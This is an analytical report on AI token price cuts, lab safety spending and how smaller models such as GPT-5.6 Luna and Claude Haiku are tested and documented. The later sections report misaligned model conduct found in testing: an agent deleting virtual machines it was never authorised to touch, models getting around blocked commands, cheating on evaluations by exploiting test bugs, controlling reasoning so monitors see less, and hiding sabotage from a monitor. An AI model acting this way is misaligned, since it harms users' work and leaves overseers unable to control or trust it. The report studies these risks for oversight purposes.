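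Labs can also offer discounts that don't appear in the basic token price. On the day of the Haiku release, Anthropic halved the price of Sonnet 5.5 cache reads, which are cheaper because the model has already processed the text. *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company also gave Team plan customers up to $500 a month in credits. Google, by contrast, plans to double the price of Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash on January 1, 2027, from $0.75 and $3.75 to $1.50 and $7.50.

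### How far serving costs fell

The effect of the July cuts on OpenAI's margin depends on how much its serving costs fell. The company credited the cuts to efficiency gains and gave figures for two of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, working under human direction, rewrote some of the low-level code that runs the models on their chips, which helped lower the cost of serving by 20%. Sol's experiments also made token generation over 15% more efficient.

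If these two gains are separate and both apply to Luna, its serving cost fell to

0.80 / 1.15 ≈ 0.70

of what it had been. The price fell to 0.20 of its old level. Suppose that serving Luna at first cost OpenAI a fraction *c* of the price. After the cut, Luna covers its serving cost only if 0.70 × *c* is less than 0.20, which means that *c* must have been below about 0.29. So at launch OpenAI was keeping more than 71 cents of every dollar after serving costs, or it made large savings that it did not quantify, or it now sells Luna at a loss. OpenAI does mention other improvements, such as better routing of work among its chips, without saying how much each one saved.

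Even if Luna remained profitable, the price cut probably reduced its margin a great deal. For example, if serving a million input tokens cost 20 cents at the original price of $1, the margin was 80 cents. If efficiency gains then lowered the serving cost to 14 cents, the margin at the new price of 20 cents would be 6 cents. The safeguard from the previous section's example, at 5 cents per million tokens, would have used one-sixteenth of the old margin but would use five-sixths of the new one.

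Terra's price, by contrast, fell by only 20%. If its serving costs fell by 30%, OpenAI now keeps a larger share of each dollar of Terra revenue. The same announcement could therefore have reduced the margin on one tier and increased it on another.

The later cuts are harder to analyze because they came with new models, whose serving costs may have little relation to those of the old ones. *OpenAI and Anthropic Reveal Cheaper AI Models* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that better caching and inference (running a trained model) made GPT-6 Sol and Luna cheaper to serve, and that "we're passing those savings directly on to users". If the savings were as large as the price cut, OpenAI still makes the same gross profit per million tokens. OpenAI gave no figure for the savings.

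Anthropic's timing suggests that it waited for a model that was cheaper to run. It kept Haiku 4.5 at $1 and $5 for ten weeks after OpenAI's July cut and lowered its price only when it released a new Haiku. A lab willing to lose money on its cheapest tier could have cut the old model's price at once. This evidence is indirect, and Anthropic may instead have had enough customers who did not want to switch.

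Company accounts cover the whole business, not just the cheap tiers. In the third quarter of 2026 OpenAI took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). It therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. This loss does not show that OpenAI sells tokens below cost, because a lab's expenses also include research and training future models.

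A lab losing this much money pays for safety work, like much of the rest of the company, with investors' money rather than earnings from Luna. Thinner margins could still affect that work by changing how much investors are willing to fund. Reuters reported that analysts thought the July cuts might increase usage but strain the finances of OpenAI and Anthropic before their expected stock market listings. Such strain would be more like the company-wide strain that Rose studied in airlines than a loss on one product would be.

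### Whether cheaper tokens bring in more money

The July cuts could pay for themselves if customers buy enough extra tokens. Constellation Research's *OpenAI cuts price of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra* reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, made a version of this argument, saying lower prices "expand the range of work that becomes practical". Mills connects this to the Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of a resource in total when technology makes it cheaper.

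Mills cites two financial firms in support. Citadel Securities found that falling token prices were increasing use and that overall spending on AI was rising. Morgan Stanley expected cheap Chinese models to increase demand for computing by bringing in customers who could not afford AI before.

These findings are about total spending, but each lab has its own safety budget. After an 80% cut, OpenAI has to sell five times as many Luna tokens to keep the same revenue. Under the assumptions above, the amount left after serving costs fell from 80 cents to 6, so OpenAI has to sell about 13 times as many to keep the same margin in dollars. Chip makers and cloud companies benefit from any additional use, while a lab benefits only if its own sales grow enough to make up for the price cut.

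OpenAI's revenue grew in the third quarter despite the July price cuts. The cuts may have had little effect on total revenue, because OpenAI left its subscription prices unchanged and the much larger September cuts to Sol came only nine days before the quarter ended. It is unclear whether Luna itself brings in more money than it did at $1.

The labs whose models are used most also do not necessarily earn the most revenue. Liu reports that eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter over a month to August were Chinese, but customers spent more on American models. Customers apparently send routine work to the cheapest model and pay more where quality matters. If so, a lab's expensive tiers may continue to fund most of its research, including safety research.

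Reuters adds that the cost of completing a task has been rising even though tokens have become cheaper, as AI companies replace flat subscriptions with usage-based charges. This is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate, which holds the quality of the result fixed, because customers can give the models longer and harder jobs. Growing bills help the labs by bringing in more revenue per customer even at lower token prices.

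Growing demand can also hurt safety work, because safety researchers need the same chips that serve customers. A cheap model that becomes very popular can leave them with less computing power even if it makes money. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team never received that much and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. This happened before GPT-4o mini existed, so the later price war cannot have caused it, but it shows that a lab can put other uses of its chips ahead of safety work.

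### What OpenAI spent on testing GPT-5.6

OpenAI used 700,000 A100 hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, the equivalent of running 10,000 chips for about three days. If renting an A100 costs between $1 and $2 an hour, this part of OpenAI's safety budget came to roughly $0.7 million to $1.4 million.

The Information reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025. The search cost between 0.01% and 0.02% of that, or less than an hour of spending at the same rate. OpenAI's research budget has probably grown since then, which would make the share smaller.

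The estimate leaves out the salaries of the people who designed the search, the work of human experts and outside testers, and the automated attacks that OpenAI still runs after release. Those may cost far more than the chips. OpenAI described its testing of the GPT-5.6 safeguards as "more intensive than for any earlier release", yet the computing for a central part of it cost about a million dollars. Spread over the 100 trillion tokens of the earlier example, that is one cent per million tokens. Revenue from a cheap tier can cover a one-off expense of this size, especially when the tier shares the cost with a flagship.

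The figure cannot show how OpenAI responded to the price war. OpenAI ran this search while Luna still cost $1 and $6, and published the system card on July 9, three weeks before it cut the price. On August 3, four days after the cut, it added further safety results for the GPT-5.6 family from GPT-Red, a model that it trains to discover new attacks on other models. OpenAI had almost certainly begun that work before the cut. Comparing the figure with the amount of testing for GPT-6 Luna would reveal more.

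OpenAI also pays for some checks each time customers use its products. According to its rate card, automatic safety reviews in Codex are free for people who sign in with a ChatGPT account and do not count toward their usage limits, so OpenAI bears the cost whatever model the customer chose. Price competition should threaten recurring expenses like these first, but OpenAI was still paying for them after it introduced GPT-6 Luna at $0.10.

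Some releases, such as Haiku 5.5, combined lower prices with tighter cybersecurity safeguards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the same with GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, and that the new safeguards were strict enough to interfere with some legitimate security research. Astra is a flagship, so it is weaker evidence about the cheap tiers, but it is still evidence against the idea that a lab must loosen its safeguards whenever it lowers a price.

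None of this evidence links a price cut to a change in safety spending. OpenAI attributed the July cuts to efficiency in its announcement and did not mention the safety budget. Reuters, Mills and Turner discuss competition, customers' bills and the labs' finances, but they don't report whether either company cut safety spending as a result or protected it. To settle the matter, a lab would have to publish its safety spending for each tier before and after a cut.

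### Less time for testing

The clearest report of reduced safety work is the *Financial Times* article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, published in April 2025, which drew on eight people familiar with the company's testing. They said the tests had become less thorough, with too little time and too few resources to find and reduce risks. Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release.

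Shorter testing can miss problems. One person who had worked on GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation. Automation could explain some of the reduction, since a computer can run thousands of standard tests overnight, but it doesn't explain as well why experts have less time to probe a model for abilities that nobody has written a test for yet.

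The newspaper's sources blamed the pressure to release new models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. Price competition is an unlikely cause. OpenAI launched o3 as one of its most expensive models, at $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and cut the price by 80% only in June 2025, two months after the newspaper's report.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* mentions "multiple weeks" of pressure-testing. That is longer than some testers had for o3 and much shorter than the six months for GPT-4, though the three figures may not cover the same activities. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request, according to its announcement, which Willison quoted. The wider release followed in July. An outside authority can therefore slow a release even while competitors push a lab to hurry.

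### When a rival releases without safeguards

Several labs have included provisions about competition in their safety frameworks, the policies that set which safeguards dangerous capabilities require. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Before using this clause, OpenAI must confirm that the risks in the world have changed. It must also announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The last condition limits how far OpenAI could follow a careless competitor, but it does not set a fixed minimum. If the rival had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet the condition with rather weak ones.

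Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in 2025. If another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections, Anthropic could lower its own, on the grounds that its model would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, separates the measures Anthropic plans to take on its own from those it recommends for the whole industry. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 also made some protections depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

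The argument for these clauses is reasonable. If anyone can already download a model that helps with cyberattacks, blocking the same help in Luna protects few people and inconveniences many. The argument fails when each lab applies it to the others, because every relaxation gives the next lab a reason to relax its own requirements. It is also weaker for harms to a model's own users. If ChatGPT handles conversations about suicide badly, it does no less harm because a rival handles them badly too.

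A rival's lower price alone does not trigger the OpenAI and Anthropic clauses. But the competitors that forced prices down in 2026 included Chinese labs whose models anyone can download, and anyone who runs a model on their own computer can remove the developer's monitors and classifiers. If such a model reached the High level in OpenAI's framework, it could put pressure on Luna's price and give OpenAI grounds to change the safeguards it requires. If OpenAI then weakened a safeguard, an outsider would have trouble telling whether it had acted on those grounds or because of the price pressure. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment would help, provided that the company gave its reasons.

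### Pressure from price and pressure from speed

Price pressure and time pressure should affect different parts of safety work. A lab short of time will cut the tests that delay a release, which affects the flagship at least as much as the smaller models because being first matters most for the flagship. A lab short of money on a cheap tier has more reason to save on monitors and classifiers. The *Financial Times* report fits the first pattern. OpenAI announced no activation classifiers for GPT-5.6 Luna, which could fit the second, but it described Luna's safeguards before it cut the price, so the July price war cannot have caused the omission.

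A lab that competes on price by releasing new models also comes under pressure to test them quickly. OpenAI lowered the price of GPT-5.6 Luna in July with no new model to test and no release to delay. In September it halved Luna's price again by releasing GPT-6 Luna, a different model that needed its own evaluations. Anthropic did the same with Haiku 5.5.

Between late June and mid-November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2, most of them in more than one tier. Testers had six months for GPT-4 alone, which is longer than OpenAI took to release all four. Computing power is cheap enough for automated tests to keep up with this pace, as the GPT-5.6 figures show, but specialists in weapons, cybersecurity or mental health can examine only a limited number of models in five months. A lab with too few specialists has to choose which tiers they examine.

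## Which safety tests the smaller models are given

The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind call for the most testing when a model is more capable than earlier ones. A small model released beside a flagship usually isn't more capable than earlier models, so a lab can often follow its framework while testing the small model lightly. OpenAI and Anthropic have run many automated tests on their small models, but OpenAI has reserved most of the slow testing by experts for its flagships.

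### What triggers testing

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or updated release that has "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" and poses risks the company has not already addressed. It sets two thresholds, High and the more dangerous Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. A distilled model is covered if it shows "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, decides unclear cases.

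OpenAI first runs a set of automated tests on each covered model. For each test, it has chosen in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The group can then ask for a "deep dive", which can include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or an evaluation by an outside organisation. Because the deep dive is optional, a small model can complete the process on automated tests alone.

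A footnote in the framework covers models that OpenAI makes by distilling another model, fine-tuning it or storing it at lower precision. If the original was below High, the new model "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless OpenAI has reason to think that its capability rose significantly. The footnote offers no such exemption if the original was at High, so it could not have excused GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna from testing, even if OpenAI distilled them from Sol.

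Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting this framework. The company had found that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, and another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first for any model. OpenAI still used the High and Critical levels when it released GPT-6 Sol and Luna three weeks later. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for European rules, also keeps the older framework as the company's own policy.

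Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all the models it offers to the public, including small ones. The report must include capability and alignment evaluations for each model, though Anthropic expects to "analyze similar models collectively" where it can justify doing so. Between reports, a model gets its own risk analysis only if it is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks Anthropic has already analyzed publicly.

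A new Haiku would rarely meet that condition. If Anthropic released one just after the cut-off date for a Risk Report, the policy would allow about seven months before the next report covered it. Customers would still have some information during that time, because Anthropic also publishes system cards with its new models.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework focuses regular testing on the company's most powerful models and any model with an exceptional jump in capability. For example, Google ran its full set of dangerous-capability tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro because it was markedly better than Gemini 2.0 Pro. A Flash model weaker than the current Pro would usually fall into neither group.

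These triggers are about catastrophes. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A lab could therefore satisfy its framework without testing how its cheapest model responds to a suicidal user. Labs do run such tests for other reasons, but they have more freedom to decide which model tiers to include.

### How OpenAI tested GPT-5.6

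In July 2026, OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models High in biology and cybersecurity, the first time that smaller models in one of its families had reached High in any area. The company tested each model directly for this level. All three took four biology tests, mostly about fixing laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. They also attempted 63 hacking challenges, in which a model has to break into a system or program to retrieve hidden text, and all three passed the High mark.

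The table shows the tiers for which OpenAI reported results in some of the main tests.

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory problems in biology (High level) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hacking challenges (High level) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refusing dangerous biology requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Resisting commands hidden in tool results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answering health questions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
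| Completing a task without overwriting the user's work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Controlling its own written reasoning | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacking hardened real-world software (Critical level) | Yes | No | No |
| Simulated deployment | Yes | No | No |
| Whether a monitor can spot misbehaviour in its reasoning | Yes | No | No |
| Reasoning about how it will be graded | Yes | No | No |
| Evaluations by outside organisations | Yes | No | No |

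Most of the tests that cover all three tiers have fixed questions or tasks and automatic marking. Once OpenAI has built such a test, running it on another model takes little more than computing time. Several of the tests reported only for Sol take much more work. In the Critical-level cybersecurity test, Sol spent days looking for exploitable flaws in widely used software, including browsers, while OpenAI supervised and redirected the searches.

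Simulated deployment is also harder for programming than for ordinary conversation. In a chat, the model only has to rewrite the last reply of an old conversation. But a programming agent runs commands and reacts to the results, so OpenAI had to use a second model to imitate those results, based on a copy of the original code.

A lab trying to save money and a lab that ignored cost and tested according to danger would both divide the tests in roughly this way. The July price cut came too late to explain the division. OpenAI left the smaller tiers out of simulated deployment, a method it was still extending. This is the strongest evidence for cost or convenience as the reason, because low capability is a poor reason to leave them out.

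OpenAI did not report simulating its internal programming work with Luna, although it recommends Luna for carrying out programming plans that Sol has made. This gap is important because in that simulation Sol took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. OpenAI also described a case from its internal monitoring in which a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers). Sol could not find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code.

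OpenAI also left Luna out of its test of how well models can control their reasoning, and gave no reason. These models write out a chain of thought before answering, which monitors can read for signs of bad behaviour. Monitoring works less well if a model can shape that text at will. OpenAI used more than 13,000 tasks that pair a problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing it entirely in lowercase. When its reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long, Sol followed the instruction 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Terra's rate stayed near the low level of earlier models, which is the safer result.

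Five outside organisations evaluated Sol, but OpenAI reported no such evaluations of Terra or Luna. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested Sol's knowledge of biology and concluded that it could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. Irregular, a security company, gave it 197 challenges involving current software and hardware, and it solved 19. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested its hacking skills and whether it would sabotage safety research. METR measured how long a software task it could complete alone, and Apollo Research looked for deception and scheming.

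OpenAI's framework allows this choice. The company promises outside capability testing when it judges that a release warrants deeper examination, and then only "when available and feasible". Because outside testers are scarce, a lab has good reason to send them its most capable model. Whether their findings also apply to the other two models depends on what they tested.

### When a flagship's results apply to a smaller model

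In the Critical-level cybersecurity test, Sol found promising flaws but did not turn any into a complete, working attack. OpenAI took this as evidence that Sol was below Critical. It extended that conclusion to Terra and Luna because they are smaller and did worse on simpler tests, such as the hacking challenges.

The argument can be written in one line. If *D* is a model's dangerous capability and *T* is the Critical threshold, then

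*D*(Luna) ≤ *D*(Sol) < *T*.

Cybersecurity tests give good support to the first part, that Luna is no more dangerous than Sol. Sol solved 96.7% of the hacking challenges, Terra came second and Luna third. The order was the same on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn 869 known software flaws into working attacks.

This reasoning can show that a small model is below a threshold, but not that it is above one. Sol's High rating didn't establish whether Luna was also High, so OpenAI had to test Luna for that level directly.

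Some of the outside results have the same limitation. UK AISI found that Sol could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in seven of ten attempts. This doesn't establish whether Luna could do the same, though if Sol had failed every time, Luna would very probably have failed too. Three weeks later, Luna's tokens cost one twenty-fifth as much as Sol's.

The second part of the argument, that Sol is below the threshold, depends on how well the testers brought out its abilities. OpenAI treats any single measurement as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out. If the company underestimated Sol, it may have underestimated all three tiers, and a separate test of Terra would have been another chance to notice the error.

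Sol cheated unusually often on METR's software tasks, for example by exploiting bugs in the test, so METR did not consider the result a robust measure of what the model can do. The result is therefore not a firm upper limit on Sol's capabilities, let alone on Terra's or Luna's. METR judged from other evidence that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research.

Low prices raise a further difficulty, because an attacker can afford many more attempts with a cheap model. Suppose that Sol succeeds at some attack in 20% of attempts and Luna in only 2%. After the July price cut, 25 attempts with Luna cost as much as one with Sol, if both use the same number of tokens. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of Luna's succeeds is

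1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.40,

or twice Sol's chance for the same money. This works best where a computer can check automatically whether an attack succeeded, as it often can in hacking.

The calculation has limits, because repeating an attack does not help if Luna can never carry it out, and 25 attempts give OpenAI's monitors 25 chances to notice. OpenAI also gave Sol a lot of computing power in the Critical-level test, so an attacker would need a very large number of Luna attempts to match it. Still, a model can become more dangerous per dollar without becoming more capable. Under OpenAI's framework, a significant change in how the company offers an existing model can trigger a new assessment. The framework's examples are customer fine-tuning, releasing the model's weights (its parameters) and adding major features, and they do not include price cuts.

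A smaller model, Terra, scored highest of the three tiers on one of the four High-level biology tests. The test covers tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that experts seldom write down. Terra scored 84.1%, above the 80% expert baseline, although Sol led on the other three tests. The tacit knowledge test has only 60 questions, so the standard error of a score like Terra's is nearly five percentage points.

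OpenAI's scoring may also have helped Terra. The company counted refusals as correct answers, to avoid underestimating a model that knew the answer but declined to give it. This adjustment raised GPT-5.4 Thinking's score from 65% to 83.8%. Terra may have come first because it refused more often, or by luck. The result is weak evidence that Terra knows more than Sol, but it is a good reason to run such an inexpensive test on every tier.

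There is no general reason to expect a smaller model to behave more or less safely than a larger one. GPT-5.6 Sol was better than Terra and Luna at finishing complex tasks without overwriting a user's work, but it had more control over its reasoning than Terra, which is worse for monitoring. In tests OpenAI published in September, Sol tried to get around a blocked command in 7.3% of runs and Luna in 4.3%. A lab that assumed Luna behaved like Sol would have been too optimistic about whether Luna would overwrite a user's work and too pessimistic about whether it would try to get around a blocked command.

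Closely related models can also behave very differently. Apollo Research found that Sol mentioned it might be in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. If two successive flagships can differ this much, Apollo's findings about Sol are a weak guide to how Terra and Luna behave.

For models that reach High in any area, OpenAI's framework lists a safeguards report on misalignment as one possible response, because a model with dangerous skills could cause harm without a malicious user. Terra and Luna are now in that group, so evidence about their own behaviour is relevant to severe harm as well as everyday harm.

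### The shorter route for Claude Haiku 4.5

When Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, its two most recent models, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, both had the stricter ASL-3 protections, which left open whether a smaller model needed them too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version then in force, called for the governance of risk to be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". Anthropic chose what it called "rule-out" evaluations for Haiku 4.5 because it belonged to a smaller model class.

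A rule-out evaluation only has to show that a model is below a dangerous level, so testers don't need to find the limits of what it can do. Anthropic ran automated tests on the final version of Haiku 4.5 in two areas, biology and autonomy (how well a model can work without human help). It found that the model was well below the ASL-3 thresholds and performed about as well as Claude Sonnet 4, an older model released under ASL-2. It therefore gave Haiku 4.5 the ASL-2 protections, which are lighter than those for ASL-3.

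Anthropic mainly saved expert time. In explaining its decision, it cited automated test results but no trials in which people tried to use Haiku for dangerous work. Automated tests can miss abilities that nobody thought to test for, but this risk is smaller for a model that scores far below the threshold than for one just under it. Anthropic could also check its result against Sonnet 4, which people had already been using.

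Anthropic did not shorten the behaviour evaluations in the same way. It ran its standard set on Haiku 4.5, including conversations of up to 15 turns on subjects such as biological weapons and romance scams. The child safety tests followed the same procedure as those for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also tested Haiku for political bias, misuse as a programming agent, resistance to hidden commands and misbehaviour in simulated workplaces.

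Some of Haiku 4.5's results would have been hard to predict from tests of a larger model. In the political tests, Anthropic asked each model to argue both sides of an issue and compared the answers. Haiku 4.5 treated the two sides substantially differently in 10% of cases, compared with 3.3% for Sonnet 4.5. It was also less even-handed when it had more time to think, which was not true of most earlier models.

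The tests also showed that Haiku 4.5 did worse than its predecessor, Haiku 3.5, when asked how to make smallpox virus from scratch. Haiku 3.5 refused, while Haiku 4.5 gave long warnings and then a theoretical outline. Anthropic judged the outline far too vague to help anyone do harm, but said it was working on more consistent refusals.

Overall, Anthropic cut back on safety tests only where a model's low capability justified it. This pattern fits low capability as the reason for lighter testing much better than it fits low price. Pogorelec reported that Haiku 5.5, released a year later at a far lower price, also received its own cybersecurity tests, even though the larger Claude models were far stronger in that area.

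### GPT-6 Sol and Luna

By September 2026, OpenAI's flagship model, Astra, was at the Critical level in cybersecurity, so its results could not show whether the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna were below that level. OpenAI ran automated cybersecurity tests on both and compared GPT-6 Sol with GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already found to be below Critical.

On a test of recently disclosed software flaws, Astra's best success rate at building working attacks was 31.5%, compared with 5.5% for GPT-6 Sol, and Luna built none. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that Sol and Luna were High but below Critical, a conclusion that rests mainly on their own scores.

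In biology, OpenAI did rely on another model's results to skip some tests on GPT-6 Luna. It ran the High-level tests on both Luna and Sol, but the Critical-level tests only on Sol. OpenAI said Critical-level testing "was not required" for Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every High-level test. On virology, for example, Luna scored 49.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5%.

This assumes that a model that does worse on the High-level tests will also do worse on the Critical-level ones. The two sets measure rather different skills. The High-level tests mostly involve solving laboratory problems, while the Critical-level tests mostly involve designing biological molecules or predicting how they will behave.

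GPT-6 Sol took both sets of tests, so its scores offer a small check on the assumption. It did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on virology and on another test of laboratory problems, but slightly better on two of the four Critical-level tests. In one, a model predicts which altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble properly. GPT-6 Sol scored 0.534 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.529, where 1 is a perfect ranking. In the other, on coronaviruses' ability to enter cells, GPT-6 Sol scored 0.463 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.43. GPT-6 Sol also scored slightly higher than Astra on both.

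Differences this small could easily be noise, and all the scores were below OpenAI's Critical thresholds of 0.60 and 0.75. Still, the differences suggest that how models rank on one set of tests does not reliably predict how they rank on the other. OpenAI's conclusion about Luna is very likely right anyway, because Luna would have had to score about 13% higher than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach even the nearest threshold. But if OpenAI skipped the automated tests to save money, it probably did not save much.

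OpenAI's behaviour evaluations were broader for GPT-6 Luna than for GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI tested whether the new model would get around a blocked command, ignore a warning, take a forbidden shortcut on a hard hacking problem, misreport its programming work or hide that its search tool was broken. It also tested whether Luna would follow instructions from unknown AI agents on a message board. The original GPT-5.6 report included none of these tests. GPT-6 Luna's input price was a tenth of what GPT-5.6 Luna's had been at launch.

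The number of published behaviour tests rose while the price fell, which is evidence against the idea that cheaper models always get less testing. This may be partly because OpenAI had already prepared these tests for Astra and could reuse them with little extra work.

Reusing a flagship's test can give misleading results when the smaller model is too weak to reach the situation that matters. Luna found the message board in 76% of runs, while every other model found it in at least 96%. OpenAI sensibly counted only the runs in which a model had found the board. Otherwise, Luna would have received credit for good behaviour in runs where it never found the board.

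OpenAI still reported its most demanding behaviour tests only for GPT-6 Sol, not for Luna. It simulated GPT-6 Sol's deployment on more than 50,000 of OpenAI's own programming tasks and found 42 cases of serious misbehaviour, down from 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also tested whether GPT-6 Sol could hide sabotage from a monitor. It reported no evaluations by outside organisations for either GPT-6 Sol or Luna.

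OpenAI again left Luna out of the test of how well models can control their reasoning, this time explaining that the omission was "in line with previous system cards". Precedent is a weak reason, especially since models' control had grown. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the test's instruction in 16.1% of cases, GPT-6 Sol in 23.2% and Astra in 60.9% when they wrote between 750 and 1,250 tokens of reasoning, a length at which control is easier. Luna may well score lower than all three, as Terra scored lower than Sol in July. But the test runs automatically, and Luna is the model OpenAI gives to its free users.

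## What labs publish about the safety of smaller models

Outsiders can judge how a lab tested a small model only from what the lab publishes. In April 2025, OpenAI released two small models with no system card. Between late June and late October 2026, it published six safety documents covering its cheapest model, Luna, while cutting the price of that tier by 90%. OpenAI therefore published more about its cheapest models as price competition grew, although price pressure would be expected to have the opposite effect.

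### Eleven releases compared

The table covers 11 releases of cheaper models. "Hidden commands" are instructions that an attacker plants in a web page or file for a model to read. "Dangerous capabilities" are mainly skills in biology and cybersecurity.

| Model | Release | Safety document | Form | Main safety topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini and nano | April 14, 2025 | None at release | None | None |
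| o4-mini | April 16, 2025 | Same day | Card shared with o3 | Harmful content, jailbreaks, dangerous capabilities |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (preview) | April 17, 2025 | About two weeks later | Own card | Harmful answers to text and images |
| GPT-5 mini and nano models | August 7, 2025 | Same day | Mostly an appendix to the GPT-5 card | Factual errors in the main text, other tests in the appendix |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 19, 2025 | Same day | Own card | Misuse, hidden commands, deception, political bias, dangerous capabilities |
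| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 15, 2025 | October 2025 | Own card | Misuse, child safety, political bias, hidden commands, reward hacking, dangerous capabilities |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna | July 9, 2026 | June 26 and July 9 | Cards shared with Sol | Harmful content, hidden commands, health, overwriting users' work, dangerous capabilities |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, ChatGPT version | August 6, 2026 | Same day | Update shared with Sol | Harmful content, users under 18, health, factual errors, dangerous capabilities |
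| GPT-6 Luna | September 22, 2026 | Same day | Appendix to the Astra card, shared with Sol | As in August, plus deception and obeying blocks and warnings |
| GPT-6 Luna, ChatGPT version | October 8, 2026 | October 7 | Update shared with Sol | As in September, plus a new mental health test |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | October 2026 | October 26 | Addendum to the Astra card | Much the same as for GPT-6 Luna |

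OpenAI usually reports on a small model in the same document as a larger one. This makes the tiers easy to compare, because their scores come from the same tests and appear side by side. But OpenAI's commentary tends to be about the larger model. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for the August update, discusses a statistically significant decline in how Sol handled simulated conversations about self-harm. It does not comment on Luna's results in those conversations, although Luna was the model OpenAI was giving to free users.

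### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano to developers on April 14, 2025. Low cost was a large part of their appeal. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-4.1 model family*, the mini model performed about as well as GPT-4o, with half the delay before an answer, and cost 83% less.

None of the three GPT-4.1 models had a system card. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, who said that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" and that the company would therefore not release a separate card for it.

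Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, replied in the same article that safety reports were voluntary, so each company could decide whether and when to publish one. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a policy group, argued that GPT-4.1's better performance made a report more important, because a more capable model can do more harm. In 2023, OpenAI had itself called system cards a key part of its approach to accountability.

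OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with the most capable models available, and by that standard it added little new danger. OpenAI's critics compared it with GPT-4o, the model many customers would be replacing. If OpenAI applied its standard consistently, almost no cheap model would need a system card, however capable cheap models became.

OpenAI did not apply the standard consistently even that week. On April 16 it released o3 and a small model, o4-mini, with a joint system card. The exemption for GPT-4.1 covered the largest model in the family as well as the two small ones. Neither size nor price therefore seems to have decided which models got a card.

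Outsiders soon ran their own tests. The AI safety researcher Owain Evans found that GPT-4.1 gave harmful or hostile answers more often than GPT-4o after both were further trained on insecure computer code. SplxAI, a security company, ran about 1,000 simulated cases and found that GPT-4.1 strayed off topic and allowed deliberate misuse more often than GPT-4o. A system card might well not have covered Evans's result, since labs rarely publish tests of models that customers have retrained. But system cards normally cover resistance to misuse, and developers had to learn from a third party how well GPT-4.1 resisted it.

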